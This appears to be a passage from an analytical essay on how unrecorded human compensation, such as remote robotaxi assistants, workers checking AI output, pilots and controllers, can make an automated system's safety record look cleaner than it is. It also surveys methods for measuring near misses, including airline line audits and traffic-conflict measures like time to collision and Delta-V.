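Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. Staff at most of the companies only give guidance, and the office found no research or federal standard on how much delay is safe for guidance. Tesla, the exception, said its staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 mph, so its missing figures on delay matter more than the other companies'.

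Every company also said that its software would ignore dangerous advice from a remote worker. Markey's office doubts this because an NTSB investigation found that a Waymo illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote worker. The case is evidence that a person's answer can determine what the car does in a dangerous situation.

Markey argues that frequent help would undermine the companies' claims about autonomy. That may be so, but their refusal to give a number is only weak evidence that the number is high. A company with an impressively low figure would have some reason to publish it, but might also withhold it to avoid helping competitors, or because a raw count would not distinguish a question about a parked van from one about a red light. In the letter asking NHTSA to investigate, Markey (2026) accepts that remote staff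 are not inherently unsafe and may be "an important redundancy mechanism". If they are, that supports the second view.

### How much remote staff could be doing

Waymo has 70 agents to help 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. If every agent were always busy, each car would get an average of 84 seconds of attention per hour. The agents therefore cannot be driving the cars continuously, and Waymo says they never control the cars directly.

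By the same figures, agents have ample time to help occasionally. Waymo's cars drove about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026, or roughly 550,000 a day. Seventy agents on duty around the clock provide 1,680 hours of work a day, or about 3,000 hours per million miles. By Waymo's own benchmark, its cars have about three fewer injury crashes per million miles than human drivers would. In principle, three well-timed answers in those 3,000 hours could account for all of that advantage.

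Communication delays make it very unlikely that remote agents are preventing Waymo's collisions. At 25 mph, a car covers about 11 meters per second. With a delay of 250 milliseconds in each direction, it would travel more than 5 meters before an answer arrived, even if the agent responded instantly. An agent would also need at least another second or so to understand the scene. Most collisions at intersections, where Waymo has much of its advantage, develop too quickly for a remote agent to prevent them.

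The agents could be responsible for safety in slower situations, where the car can stop and wait for an answer, such as the school bus, a traffic light that the software can't read, or a closed or flooded road. These situations are probably too rare to affect an average crash rate much. They also come in bursts, as in the San Francisco power cut of December 2025, so a ratio of 43 cars per agent is a poor guide to the agents' workload in the worst hour.

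The second view therefore seems mostly wrong about remote staff and Waymo's overall crash rate, but it may well be right about some of the rare situations. Finding out would require Waymo to publish how often staff help, what they are asked, and what the car would have done without an answer. The last matters most because a car that would have stayed put might have blocked traffic, while one that would have driven on might have hit someone.

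### Hours spent checking AI output

The evidence for unrecorded help in offices comes mainly from surveys. The most widely quoted, the Work AI Index, popularized the word *botsitting* for the work of making AI usable. Hinds and colleagues define it as giving AI the context it lacks, supervising its output, debugging its mistakes and cleaning up afterwards. Between December 2025 and January 2026, they surveyed 6,000 full-time workers who do most of their work on computers, half of them in the United States and the rest in Britain and Australia. The workers reported spending an average of 6.4 hours a week on botsitting.

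The survey comes from the Work AI Institute, which belongs to the software company Glean, although several of the researchers work at universities. Glean sells an AI platform that connects to a customer's own data (Glean, *Workers Say AI Saves 11 Hours a Week*, 2026), so it has a commercial interest in the finding that workers lose hours because their AI tools lack context. Hinds and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leans toward senior staff, technology companies and heavy AI users.

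Crick (2026), in *Botsitting*, cautions against treating the 6.4 hours as independently measured working time, because people misremember how they spent a week and classify the same activity differently. A second survey, by the consultancy BCG (2026), found that nearly half of respondents spend more time managing and directing AI than doing the work itself. This finding also lends some support to the view that people compensate for AI errors, but directing an AI system is not the same as catching its errors.

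That distinction also matters for the Glean figure. Glean's *The hidden work of making AI usable* attributes 2.3 of the 6.4 hours to supplying context, 2.2 to supervising output and 1.7 to debugging. Supplying context may prevent errors but doesn't catch them, so at most about four hours go to finding and fixing mistakes. Much of that time presumably goes to answers that are too generic or badly worded, which would at worst have embarrassed someone. The hours also don't measure how much harm was prevented, since a reviewer can spend an afternoon reading correct invoices, then notice in ten seconds that an agent is about to pay one of them twice.

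How often people make corrections is more informative. In the Glean survey, 77 percent of workers had corrected or redone AI-assisted work in the previous month, and 30 percent did so at least weekly. If an organization counted every dangerous error its staff caught, it could calculate both unknowns in the formula, e and c, because the rate of caught errors, ec, and the rate of recorded harms, e(1 − c), add up to e.

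Deciding which corrections to count is difficult. Suppose that staff make 98 corrections per 10,000 tasks and that two other errors get through and cause harm. If every correction prevented a harm, the agent makes 100 dangerous errors per 10,000 tasks and people catch 98 percent of them. If 96 of the corrections only improved the wording, the agent makes four dangerous errors and people catch half of them.

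Crick and his co-authors also distinguish oversight that an organization has planned from the extra work that appears when the plan proves incomplete. They use *botsitting* only for the extra work. A planned review has a budget and a person responsible for it, so somebody would probably notice if it stopped. Unplanned work is easier to lose by accident. A company could keep every formal approval step and still lose much of its protection, for example by laying off the bookkeeper who happened to look over the agent's payments each Friday.

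The Glean survey also contains evidence that people don't reliably catch AI's mistakes. Thirty-nine percent of workers said they sometimes deliver AI-assisted work without fully checking it, 41 percent said they sometimes deliver work they couldn't explain, and 12 percent said they knowingly pass on output they believe is wrong. If recorded harm from this work is low, careful checking by the person who used the AI cannot be the whole reason. Most of the errors that get through may be harmless, someone later in the process may catch them, or they may cause harm that nobody traces back to the AI.

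## The view that people and machine should be judged together

The first two views disagree about how much of a clean record to credit to the machine and how much to the people around it. Some safety researchers doubt that the split is worth making. They work in resilience engineering, a field that took shape in the 2000s and whose leading figures include the psychologist Erik Hollnagel, the engineer David Woods and the physician Richard Cook. They argue that hospitals, cockpits and control rooms run safely because the people in them keep adjusting to each other's mistakes, to faulty equipment and to instructions that don't fit the situation. Asking how safe a robotaxi would be if nobody reacted to it may then be like asking how safe an airline pilot would be without a copilot, controllers or mechanics, a question that has an answer but describes conditions in which no airline operates.

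Cook's *How Complex Systems Fail* calls human practitioners "the adaptable element of complex systems" and says they often adjust from moment to moment to get the work done while avoiding accidents. It adds that after an accident, people readily see that somebody took a gamble, but they seldom notice that successful outcomes come from gambles too.

### Studying why work goes right

Hollnagel contrasts two ways of thinking about safety, which he calls Safety-I and Safety-II. EUROCONTROL's *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, a white paper from the European air traffic organization, explains the difference with an activity that fails once in 10,000 times. Under Safety-I, safety means having few failures, so investigators look for the cause of the one failure and try to remove that cause. They assume that the other 9,999 attempts went right because the equipment worked and people followed the procedures.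 On this view, people are mainly a source of error.

Under Safety-II, safety means that as many things as possible go right, and they go right largely because people adapt their work to the conditions. Investigators should therefore study the 9,999 cases that go right as well as the one that goes wrong. EUROCONTROL adds that an organization with a perfect record under Safety-I has nothing left to measure, which makes it hard to justify spending more on safety.

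If people catch 99 percent of dangerous errors, the formula from the first section implies that one failure in 10,000 operations corresponds to 100 dangerous errors, of which people caught 99. The 9,999 operations without a failure would then consist of those 99 rescues and 9,900 operations with no dangerous error. A count of failures does not distinguish between the two.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, rejects this account of the field's history. In *Safety III* (2020), she argues that what Hollnagel calls Safety-I bears little or no resemblance to what safety engineers have done for at least 70 years. A later paper with the same main title, *Safety III* (2026), gives the example of radiation therapy, where engineers analyze diagnosis, treatment planning and hospital procedures along with the machine that delivers the dose. If Leveson is right, Safety-II is less of a break with the past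 than its supporters suggest. But the radiation example also supports judging people and machine together, and a count of failures leaves out rescues whoever is right about the history.

### How airlines audit ordinary flights

Aviation has a well-developed method, the Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), for studying flights on which nothing went wrong. Klinect, Murray and colleagues (2003), in *Line Operation Safety Audits (LOSA)*, trace it to 1994, when Delta Air Lines wanted to know whether pilots used their teamwork training on real flights. Researchers from the University of Texas and the airline watched more than 450 flights from the cockpit's spare seat. In 1996, Continental Airlines became the first airline to have observers record errors and hazards as well.

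*Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA)* (2002), published by the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, explains why such audits are needed. Accident investigators see only failures, and pilots in training fly by the book. Incident reports depend on people recognizing that something is worth reporting, which they may not do if a shortcut has become normal. ICAO writes that errors caught in time "for practical purposes, do not exist", and accident records do leave them out.

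An audit goes roughly as follows:

1. Management and the pilots' union sign an agreement that nobody will use the observations for discipline. Each side lists people it would accept as observers, and the airline invites those on both lists.
2. The observers, most of them ordinary pilots from the same airline, train for five days, including two days of practice observations.
3. The airline chooses which fleets to study. ICAO recommends about 50 randomly selected crews for a large fleet and about 30 for a smaller one, and regards fewer than 25 as case studies.
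4. An observer asks a crew for permission, sits behind them on a scheduled flight and takes brief notes.
5. The observer then writes up the flight, which often takes three or four hours.
6. An analyst and several airline representatives check the entries against the airline's procedures and correct mistakes.
7. The airline picks problems to work on, reports the results to its pilots and may repeat the audit two or three years later.

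Observers separate threats, which come from outside the crew, such as bad weather, a malfunction or a controller's mistake, from errors, which are the crew's own departures from procedures or intentions. For each error, observers record whether the crew trapped it, made it worse or failed to respond. They also record whether the error was inconsequential, led to another error or put the aircraft in an "undesired state", such as the wrong altitude.

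Recording the response separately from the outcome shows whether somebody caught an error or nobody noticed it and it happened to do no harm. The threat entries also record how people compensate for others' mistakes. If pilots discover that ground staff loaded the wrong amount of fuel, the observer records a threat and how the crew handled it.

The audits work only if pilots fly as they normally would when an observer is present. Observers therefore leave out names, dates and flight numbers, and a trusted outside body can hold the data. Any crew can refuse to be observed without giving a reason, and Klinect and colleagues recommend suspending an audit if many do. They knew of no airline that had disciplined a pilot over an observation in more than 2,200 audited flights.

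Crews often have to manage threats and errors, even on routine flights. The Flight Safety Foundation, a nonprofit, reports that observers in IranAir's first audit recorded at least one threat on 73 percent of 132 flights. The average was 2.19 threats per flight, and the most on any one flight was seven. ICAO calls errors inevitable on any typical flight.

Few public figures show how many errors have no consequences, partly because American airlines are not required to share their audit results, even with their regulator (FAA, *Line Operations Safety Audits*, 2006). ICAO states that most errors on routine flights have no negative consequences, but gives no percentage. A similar audit of aircraft maintenance in Britain, covered by the Flight Safety Foundation, found errors in 86 percent of observations. Most of the errors were inconsequential, but in 34 percent of observations errors led to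 an undesired state, typically a part of the aircraft that nobody had checked for damage.

Observers also record minor breaches that could hardly hurt anyone, so these percentages are not underlying error rates in the sense used here. The samples are also too small to rule out rare dangers. By the rule of three, a dangerous error that observers never see on 50 flights could still occur on up to 6 percent of flights. An audit of this kind is a good way to find out what people routinely cope with, but it is much less reliable for estimating how often they will fail to cope.

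Audit data also cast some doubt on the idea that safety comes from people adapting. The Flight Safety Foundation reports that in the archive of past audits, flights with no deliberate rule-breaking averaged 2.1 unintentional errors, compared with 3.9 on flights with one deliberate breach. Both groups faced about the same number of threats, so harder flights do not obviously explain the difference. Careless crews may both break more rules and make more errors, and a deliberate breach is not always a skillful adjustment. Still, anyone who praises staff for working around the rules should check whether the workarounds help.

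### The collision near Reagan National Airport

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over the Potomac River in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The crash involved no AI system, but pilots and controllers had for years been compensating for a helicopter route that ran beneath the approach to runway 33 at Reagan National Airport. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a helicopter flying at its 200-foot limit over the river's east bank would have been only about 75 feet below a plane on the normal path to that runway.

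Standard rules in that airspace require airplanes and helicopters to stay 1.5 miles apart horizontally or 500 feet vertically. Under visual separation, a pilot who reports seeing another aircraft becomes responsible for avoiding it, and no minimum distance applies. In good weather, controllers at the airport relied mainly on this method because the standard distances would often have forced them to hold helicopters back or tell landing planes to go around.

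After the accident, the NTSB gathered several counts of encounters between airplanes and helicopters near the airport:

| What was counted | Period | Total | Average per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically, on radar | Oct. 2021–Dec. 2024 | 15,214 | 390 |
| Within 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically, on radar | Oct. 2021–Dec. 2024 | 85 | 2.2 |
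| Cockpit warnings of a nearby helicopter | 2021–2024 | 5,328 | 111 |
| Cockpit instructions to climb or descend because of a helicopter | 2021–2024 | 78 | 1.6 |
| Pilots' voluntary reports of close calls | Feb. 2020–Oct. 2024 | 85 | 1.5 |
| Controllers' mandatory reports of close calls | Mar. 2013–Mar. 2024 | 90 | 0.7 |

The radar counts cover 944,179 flights by commercial airplanes. Most of the 15,214 encounters were probably not narrow escapes, since the data do not show whether the pilots could see each other and were passing as intended. The figure is therefore not a count of rescues, but it does suggest how often safety may have depended on someone looking out of the window.

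One common measure, the rate of collision-avoidance alerts, was poor evidence about the most dangerous part of the approach. Near the airport, collision-avoidance systems issued instructions to climb or descend 13.9 times per 10,000 flights, compared with 21.7 nationally. But the systems suppress those instructions below 900 feet on descent, and the aircraft collided at about 278 feet.

Some of the controllers who were compensating for the problem had tried to get it fixed. After a near collision in the same area in 2013, a working group of tower controllers proposed moving or removing that stretch of the route, but the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did not act. A tower manager testified that controllers would "just make it work". The NTSB concluded that the FAA had failed to recognize its own inspection results as signs of traffic problems that controllers "were required to compensate"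 for.

On the night of the collision, one controller was handling both the helicopters and the airplanes near the airport. The helicopter's instructor pilot reported seeing the jet but had not positively identified it, and the controller approved visual separation. Shortly before the impact, the controller told the helicopter to pass behind the jet, but somebody in the helicopter pressed a microphone switch for 0.8 seconds and blocked those words. The jet's crew saw the helicopter about one second before they collided.

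Another Army instructor told investigators that he sometimes answered such calls before finding the other aircraft, if he knew it was far away. Controllers expected a crew asking for visual separation to have already found the other aircraft. The NTSB describes this gap between rules and practice as "normalization of deviance", a drift that can continue because nothing bad happens.

The FAA could also have learned from direct evidence, without a crash, that pilots have a limited ability to avoid each other by sight. The NTSB cites 1991 modeling of two aircraft closing at 120 knots. Even in daylight, the chance that a pilot has spotted the other aircraft does not reach 85 percent until 12 seconds before a collision.

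None of the encounters in the 39 months of radar data ended in a collision, so a record of people, aircraft and procedures together would have looked as clean as a record of any one of them. Combining the parts does not help if people count only harm. The case still supports the resilience engineers' advice to study ordinary work, because an observer in the tower on a normal evening could have learned how much depended on visual separation. ICAO had suggested in 2002 that air traffic control could use the cockpit audit.

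### When the joint record is a fair defense

Resilience engineers are right that machines should not have to meet a standard people never meet. Drivers, pilots and nurses all depend on others to catch some of their mistakes. If people and machine will keep working together as they do now, it is also right to judge them by the harm they cause together. A pedestrian is equally safe whether the software or a remote worker kept the car from moving.

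The joint record gives little support for changing the arrangement. Suppose a software agent and three reviewers handle a company's payments for a year and make one costly mistake. That record is evidence about how the agent performs with three reviewers. If the company dismisses two of the reviewers because the agent has done so well, it credits the agent with the team's record.

Judging people and machine together also raises a problem of fairness. Pilots, controllers and remote assistance staff chose their jobs, and their employers train and pay them. An airline crew can also refuse to let an auditor watch. The Miami drivers who swerved around a stopped Waymo had no such choice, and a crash record leaves out the burden on them. A company that counts bystanders as part of its safety system should also account for the burden it places on them.

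One reply is that everyone on the road already has to look out for everyone else, and nobody asks other drivers for consent before a learner joins them. Other drivers also benefit from the machine. Waymo's low rate of injury crashes at intersections suggests that its cars avoid many crashes that other people's mistakes would have caused, so drivers who share the road with them may well gain more than they give. This reply seems good for ordinary driving but weaker for a car that blocks a highway ramp for 45 minutes. It does not apply to a customer who spends an hour getting an AI agent's wrong charge reversed and gets nothing in return.

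A joint record can support a prediction if the compensation is known, staffed and likely to last. Managers who don't know about it may remove it by accident. If nobody has the time or duty to provide it, it may fail on a busy day. Even a well-staffed arrangement can weaken if traffic grows or if operators lose practice, a risk Bainbridge warned about.

The Washington arrangement did badly on all three counts. Controllers knew about the danger, but the FAA did not recognize it in its own data. One person was covering two positions, and traffic was increasing. Robotaxi companies do better with their remote staff, because they employ these workers and can count what they do, but they have no such control over bystanders. The FAA at least had years of radar data to search, whereas no rule requires robotaxi companies to count the drivers who brake or swerve to avoid their cars.

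## How road researchers measure danger without waiting for crashes

Since the late 1960s, road researchers have counted drivers who brake or swerve to avoid a crash. They wanted to find dangerous intersections before people were hurt there, and crash records were too slow and incomplete for that.

### Why crash records were not enough

The US Federal Highway Administration's *Surrogate Safety Assessment Model and Validation* (2008) describes 84 intersections without traffic lights that averaged about four crashes a year each. An intersection with a true rate of four crashes a year takes about 25 years to reach 100 crashes, and even then chance alone could easily move the count up or down by 20 percent. In three years, it could plausibly record anything from 5 to 19 crashes.

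An agency that picks the worst sites from three years of data will therefore pick some that were merely unlucky. If all 84 intersections were equally dangerous, a few would still record 16 or more crashes instead of the expected 12. If the agency treated those few with what FHWA calls "safety water", their crashes would fall by about a third over the next three years, because the bad luck is unlikely to repeat.

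*The Swedish Traffic Conflict Technique* (Laureshyn and Várhelyi, 2018), a manual for observers, adds that many crashes go unreported, especially those involving pedestrians and cyclists. A crash record also tends to show how the event ended, with little about how it began. Collecting enough crashes to draw a conclusion means waiting while people get hurt.

Conflicts are far more common than crashes. A conflict is an encounter that would end in a collision if neither party changed speed or direction. In a study that used simulated traffic, FHWA found about 20,000 conflicts for every crash. At that ratio, an intersection with four crashes a year would have some 220 conflicts a day. But the ratio depends heavily on which encounters count as conflicts, and researchers have never agreed on a single definition.

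### Brake lights and a scale of danger

The first practical method came from General Motors, where Perkins and Harris studied the accident potential of intersections (*Traffic conflict characteristics*, 1968). *Evaluation of the Traffic Conflicts Technique* (Glennon and Thorson, 1975) describes the procedure. Two people sat in a car parked 100 to 300 feet from an intersection, one counting conflicts and the other counting traffic. They watched one approach for 15 minutes, took 15 minutes to write up the data and move, then watched the opposite approach. A ten-hour day gave them two and a half hours of data on each approach.

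The observers recorded a conflict when a driver braked or changed lanes to avoid an impending collision, relying mainly on brake lights to detect braking. They also counted traffic violations, even if no other vehicle was nearby. When FHWA tried the method in three states, observers recorded 25 to 65 conflicts per 1,000 opportunities, depending on the type of maneuver. A brake light shows that a driver braked but not how urgently, so a cautious tap could count as much as an emergency stop. Washington State later had its observers grade each conflict from 1 for routine to 3 for a near miss.

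Hayward (1972), in *Near-miss determination through use of a scale of danger*, proposed a more objective scale, the time left until the two vehicles would collide. In 1977, a workshop in Oslo defined a conflict by the risk of collision if both road users' movements stayed the same. An event now counted as a conflict because of the danger that existed before anyone reacted, rather than because a driver reacted.

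### Time to collision and required deceleration

*Time to collision* is how long two road users have before they hit each other if both keep their present speed and course. When one vehicle follows another, the formula is

time to collision = gap ÷ closing speed

Suppose a car traveling at 15 meters per second (34 mph) is 20 meters behind one traveling at 5 meters per second (11 mph). The gap shrinks by 10 meters every second, so the time to collision is 2.0 seconds.

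*Required deceleration* is how hard the rear car has to brake to avoid hitting the front one:

required deceleration = closing speed² ÷ (2 × gap)

If the rear car brakes at a steady rate a, it takes v/a seconds to lose its closing speed v. Its average closing speed is v/2, so it gains v²/2a meters on the car in front. Setting that distance equal to the gap and solving for a gives the formula. In the example, 10² ÷ (2 × 20) is 2.5 m/s². Laureshyn, De Ceunynck and colleagues (2017), in *In search of the severity dimension of traffic events*, use 4 m/s² for normal braking and 8 m/s² for emergency braking, which they say nearly all cars can achieve. The driver in the example can therefore still avoid the crash by braking more gently than normal.

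The encounter is a conflict in the basic sense, since the cars will collide if neither driver does anything. But so is almost every approach to a line of cars at a red light, so researchers usually count only conflicts that pass some threshold. At 2.0 seconds, this encounter would count immediately in a study with a threshold of 2.5 seconds. It has not reached the usual threshold, which is 1.5 seconds according to *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (Salah, Li and Wang, November 2026), a review of 56 sources.

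The picture changes quickly if the driver is slow to brake:

| Delay before braking (seconds) | Gap left (meters) | Time to collision (seconds) | Required deceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 1.5 | 3.3 |
| 0.85 | 11.5 | 1.15 | 4.3 |
| 1.375 | 6.25 | 0.63 | 8.0 |

One study that Salah and colleagues cite sorted observed conflicts into clusters and set its threshold for high risk at 1.15 seconds. With that threshold, the driver could hesitate for 0.85 seconds before the encounter counted as high risk. Two teams using different thresholds could watch the same intersection and report very different numbers of conflicts without either making a mistake. A robotaxi company that published its conflict counts would also need to publish its threshold, and should preferably choose it before looking at the data.

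Time to collision can also miss danger altogether. If two cars are traveling at 30 meters per second, one five meters behind the other, the time to collision is infinite because the gap is not closing. If the front car braked, the driver behind would have almost no time to respond.

A short time to collision also doesn't necessarily mean that a crash would be severe. FHWA's *Surrogate Safety Measures From Traffic Simulation Models* reports that researchers disagree on this point, since the measure does not include the vehicles' speed. Suppose a driver leaves the ramp onto US 101 at 15 meters per second, with the stopped Waymo 30 meters ahead. The time to collision is still 2.0 seconds, but the driver has to brake at 3.75 m/s², 50% harder than in the first example. A driver who did nothing would hit the car at 15 meters per second instead of 10.

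Required deceleration captures that difference, but it assumes that the driver brakes at once and that the vehicle in front keeps a steady speed. If the driver in the original example takes a second to react, only 10 meters remain and the required deceleration doubles to 5 m/s². It rises further if the vehicle in front is slowing down. The formula is also less useful when the driver could swerve instead of braking.

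### The Swedish technique

Researchers at Lund University developed a method in the 1970s that records both time and speed. Hydén (1987), in *The development of a method for traffic safety evaluation*, set out what became its classic version. When the first road user begins an evasive action, observers note the *time to accident*, which is the time to collision at that moment, and the *conflicting speed*, which is that road user's speed. A chart converts the pair into a severity level.

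The lines on the chart are based on a car's ability to stop on dry asphalt. How hard a driver must brake depends on speed as well as time. A driver approaching a stationary obstacle at speed v, with t seconds left, has to brake at v ÷ 2t. With 1.5 seconds left, that is 3.3 m/s² at 10 meters per second but 8.3 m/s² at 25. The first is manageable on a city street, but the second, at highway speed, is slightly more than the emergency braking that Laureshyn and colleagues assume.

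The severity level can therefore be higher for a conflict that leaves more time before a collision. In an example from Laureshyn and Várhelyi, a conflict between a car and a cyclist running a red light has a time to accident of 1.1 seconds, a conflicting speed of 32 km/h and a severity of 26. Another conflict, between a cyclist and a turning car, has a shorter time to accident of 0.8 seconds but a lower speed of 11 km/h, and its severity is 25.

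Observers take a week-long course and work in stretches of one or two hours. They are supposed to be inconspicuous, so the manual advises against reflective yellow vests. Around 2000, researchers thought 30 hours at a site would yield enough serious conflicts for a safety analysis. By 2017, 75 to 80 hours were barely enough, because roads in developed countries had become safer. As a road or vehicle improves, its severe conflicts also become too rare to count quickly, though the problem is milder than with crashes.

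The technique works less well for pedestrians and cyclists because its severity scale is designed around a car's brakes. Pedestrians can stop almost instantly or jump back, and cyclists more often swerve than brake. If a pedestrian jumps away from a fast car, the conflicting speed is the pedestrian's, so the encounter gets a low severity rating. One proposed correction is to use the vehicle's speed in every conflict with a pedestrian. An audit of robotaxis would need a similar correction to avoid underrating conflicts that pedestrians resolved by getting out of the way.

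### Crossing paths and sideswipes

Canadian researchers tried the General Motors method in 1972 and 1973, then looked for a definition of conflicts with a closer link to accidents. *Post-encroachment time* came out of that work, as *Experience with Traffic Conflicts in Canada* explains. It applies when two road users cross the same spot at different times:

post-encroachment time = time the second arrives − time the first leaves

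If a cyclist clears the crossing point at 12.0 seconds on the recording and a car reaches it at 13.2 seconds, the post-encroachment time is 1.2 seconds. A value of zero means a crash.

An analyst can calculate the measure from just two observed times, without predicting what either party would have done. Salah and colleagues note that small errors in the vehicles' paths have little effect on the result. They also note that the value is available only after the event, so it cannot be used to warn the people involved in time.

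Post-encroachment time can also make a narrow escape look safe. Suppose a driver makes an emergency stop half a meter from a pedestrian, then waits six seconds to recover before driving on. The interval is long because the pedestrian left the crossing point well before the car reached it. The interval can also be short when there is little danger, as when someone deliberately steps out just behind a passing car.

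Ordinary time to collision has trouble with sideways movement. Two cars travel side by side at the same speed, one meter apart, and one drifts toward the other at half a meter per second. They will touch in two seconds, but the usual formula gives infinity because neither is catching up with the other. A two-dimensional version works as follows:

1. Calculate how long the vehicles would take to close the lengthwise gap, and do the same for the sideways gap.
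2. For each of those times, check whether the vehicles would also overlap in the other direction. If not, one would pass the other without contact.
3. Take the shortest time that passes this check.

Behera, Kharrazi and colleagues (2025), in *Two-dimensional time-to-collision measures for articulated vehicles*, extended this approach to trucks whose cab and trailer point in different directions. In 30 simulated scenarios, their formulas identified 14 of 15 sideswipes, while the existing two-dimensional formula identified 7. A simulator provides exact positions, so the formulas would probably perform worse with real sensors. For ordinary vehicles too, according to Salah and colleagues, one- and two-dimensional values can differ by roughly 20 percent even below 1.5 seconds, which is enough to move many encounters across a threshold.

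Two vehicles at an intersection may be about to miss each other by a fraction of a second. Time to collision is undefined for them because they are not strictly on a collision course, but Laureshyn and colleagues cite evidence that drivers react as if they were. The researchers therefore use the time until the later vehicle reaches the point where the two paths cross. This equals time to collision when the vehicles are on a collision course and is also defined for near misses.

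### Adding the likely injury

A gentle bump and a fatal crash can be equally close. Laureshyn and colleagues addressed this with *Delta-V*, the sudden change in velocity that a vehicle undergoes in a crash, which is a good predictor of injury. For vehicles traveling in the same direction that stick together on impact, the change for vehicle 1 is

Delta-V₁ = closing speed × m₂ ÷ (m₁ + m₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses. If the two cars in the earlier example weigh the same and collide at a closing speed of 10 meters per second, each changes speed by 5 meters per second. If the rear vehicle is instead a truck 3.85 times as heavy as the car, the car's change is 7.9 meters per second. By a rule of thumb that the share of two-vehicle crashes with a death rises with the fourth power of Delta-V, the collision with the truck would be about six times as likely to kill someone.

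This calculation assumes that nobody brakes. The researchers' *Extended Delta-V* first subtracts the speed each vehicle could lose by braking in the time available. If both could stop, the value is zero.

They tried it at an intersection in Minsk, using three days of video of cars turning left across oncoming traffic. A turning vehicle and an oncoming one arrived at about the same time on 12,342 occasions, and in 1,165 of them the turning driver went first. Assuming normal braking of 4 m/s², 564 of those encounters had a value above zero and might worry a safety analyst. Assuming emergency braking of 8 m/s² instead cut that number by more than four fifths, to 104.

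Half of the 20 most severe encounters under the emergency-braking assumption had no time-to-collision value, because the vehicles would have narrowly missed each other. A study that relied on time to collision alone would have left them out. Including them seems sensible, though researchers still have to show that a measure of this kind predicts injuries.

### From roadside observers to sensors

Conflict studies became less common after the early 1990s, mainly because paying people to watch traffic was expensive. Automated video analysis revived them. Software now detects road users, tracks them from frame to frame and calculates the measures from their paths.

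Salah and colleagues compare fixed cameras, lidar and drones. Fixed cameras are cheap, but software has to estimate distances from a flat image, which is harder in darkness or glare. Lidar measures distance directly with laser pulses, up to about 100 meters from a standard unit, and does not record faces or license plates. It performs worse in heavy rain, fog and snow. Drones can record a whole intersection from above, but they can't stay up for long, and wind disturbs their measurements. Salah and colleagues favor lidar for continuous monitoring, but they did not formally grade the quality of the studies they reviewed.

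Researchers have used sensor data from Waymo's robotaxis to calculate two-dimensional time to collision in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles. A robotaxi company should therefore be able to calculate these measures for many of the drivers who come close to its cars, including those who avoid a crash.

Sensor errors can change the results considerably. Suppose the sensor in the original example could be off by up to 1 meter in the gap and 1 meter per second in the closing speed. The true time to collision could then be anywhere from 1.7 to 2.3 seconds, and the required deceleration from 1.9 to 3.2 m/s². Required deceleration varies more because its formula squares the closing speed. Errors matter even more when the gap is closing slowly. If the measured closing speed is 1 meter per second, the same error could mean that the gap isn't closing at all.

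Tracking software can also lose track of a road user behind another vehicle or confuse two that pass close together. Salah and colleagues warn that such failures tend to occur where road users are negotiating who goes first, so a system can score well on standard tests and still miss the encounters that matter most. Engineers use filters to predict a road user's position during gaps in the data and to remove false jumps in speed, but too much smoothing could presumably hide a real emergency stop.

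Laureshyn and Várhelyi recommend that a person review the events software selects and also watch normal traffic at the site, because software finds only what someone programmed it to find. Automation does make it easier to count ordinary encounters, which is tedious by hand. That count is the best denominator for a conflict rate, because 50 conflicts in 1,000 encounters mean something different from 50 in 100,000.

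### The same numbers, whoever reacts

Most automated studies measure danger by the lowest time to collision during an encounter. Johnsson and Laureshyn (2022) explain in *Identification of evasive action in traffic interactions and conflicts* that this is largely for convenience, since software can easily find the lowest value but has trouble identifying when somebody began to react. They argue that the minimum describes the outcome of an evasive action, whereas time to accident describes the danger that prompted it.

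Suppose the rear driver in the earlier example begins braking when the time to collision is 2.0 seconds. If the driver brakes at 4 m/s², it falls no lower than 1.94 seconds, but at 3 m/s² it falls to 1.49. A study with a threshold of 1.5 seconds would count only the second encounter, even though both began with the same danger. In terms of the formula h = e(1 − c), this count depends on both the error rate and how well people respond, so it could fall because drivers became better at avoiding a robotaxi's mistakes.

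Time to collision, required deceleration and time to accident don't show who prevented a crash. Suppose a robotaxi has slowed down for no reason in front of another car. If the driver behind brakes at 3 m/s², that driver has compensated for the robotaxi's error. If the robotaxi instead accelerates at 3 m/s² and the driver behind does nothing, the gap and closing speed are the same at every moment as when the driver brakes. All three measures are therefore the same, including a time to accident of 2.0 seconds.

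## Whether near misses predict crashes

An audit that counts near misses instead of crashes is useful only to the extent that near misses predict crashes. If the two rise and fall together, a robotaxi company could learn in weeks what would take years to learn from its crash record, but otherwise it could halve its near misses without making anyone safer.

### Triangles and pyramids

The idea that near misses and crashes are linked is older than research on traffic conflicts. In 1931, Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, published a study of more than 75,000 industrial accident reports. He concluded that for each accident with a major injury there were 29 with minor injuries and 300 with none, a pattern usually drawn as a triangle. Hydén later drew a similar pyramid for traffic, with ordinary encounters at the base, then potential, slight and serious conflicts,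 and crashes at the top.

Later researchers found very different proportions. In 1966, Frank Bird used 1.7 million reports to calculate that there were 600 near misses for each serious injury. A 1991 study of work in confined spaces found only 1.2 minor injuries for each serious injury or death. Heinrich's original files no longer exist, so nobody can check his figure of 300.

Minor events usually outnumber serious ones, so finding some kind of triangle is unsurprising and proves little. Predicting serious accidents from minor ones depends on Heinrich's further claim that both have the same causes. Knipling and af Wåhlberg point out in *The Heterogeneity Principle* that Heinrich called the predominant causes "identical" in 1941, but that the 1980 edition of his book allowed that severe accidents might arise from different circumstances.

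The formula h = e(1 − c) helps to explain why the ratio matters here. If near misses are dangerous errors that somebody caught in time, they occur at the rate ec, while crashes occur at the rate e(1 − c). The number of crashes per near miss is then (1 − c)/c, which depends only on the catch rate. So anyone who multiplies near misses by a fixed ratio to forecast crashes is assuming that people always catch the same share of errors. (On the road, the driver who made the mistake often corrects it too, so c is broader here than other people's compensation.)

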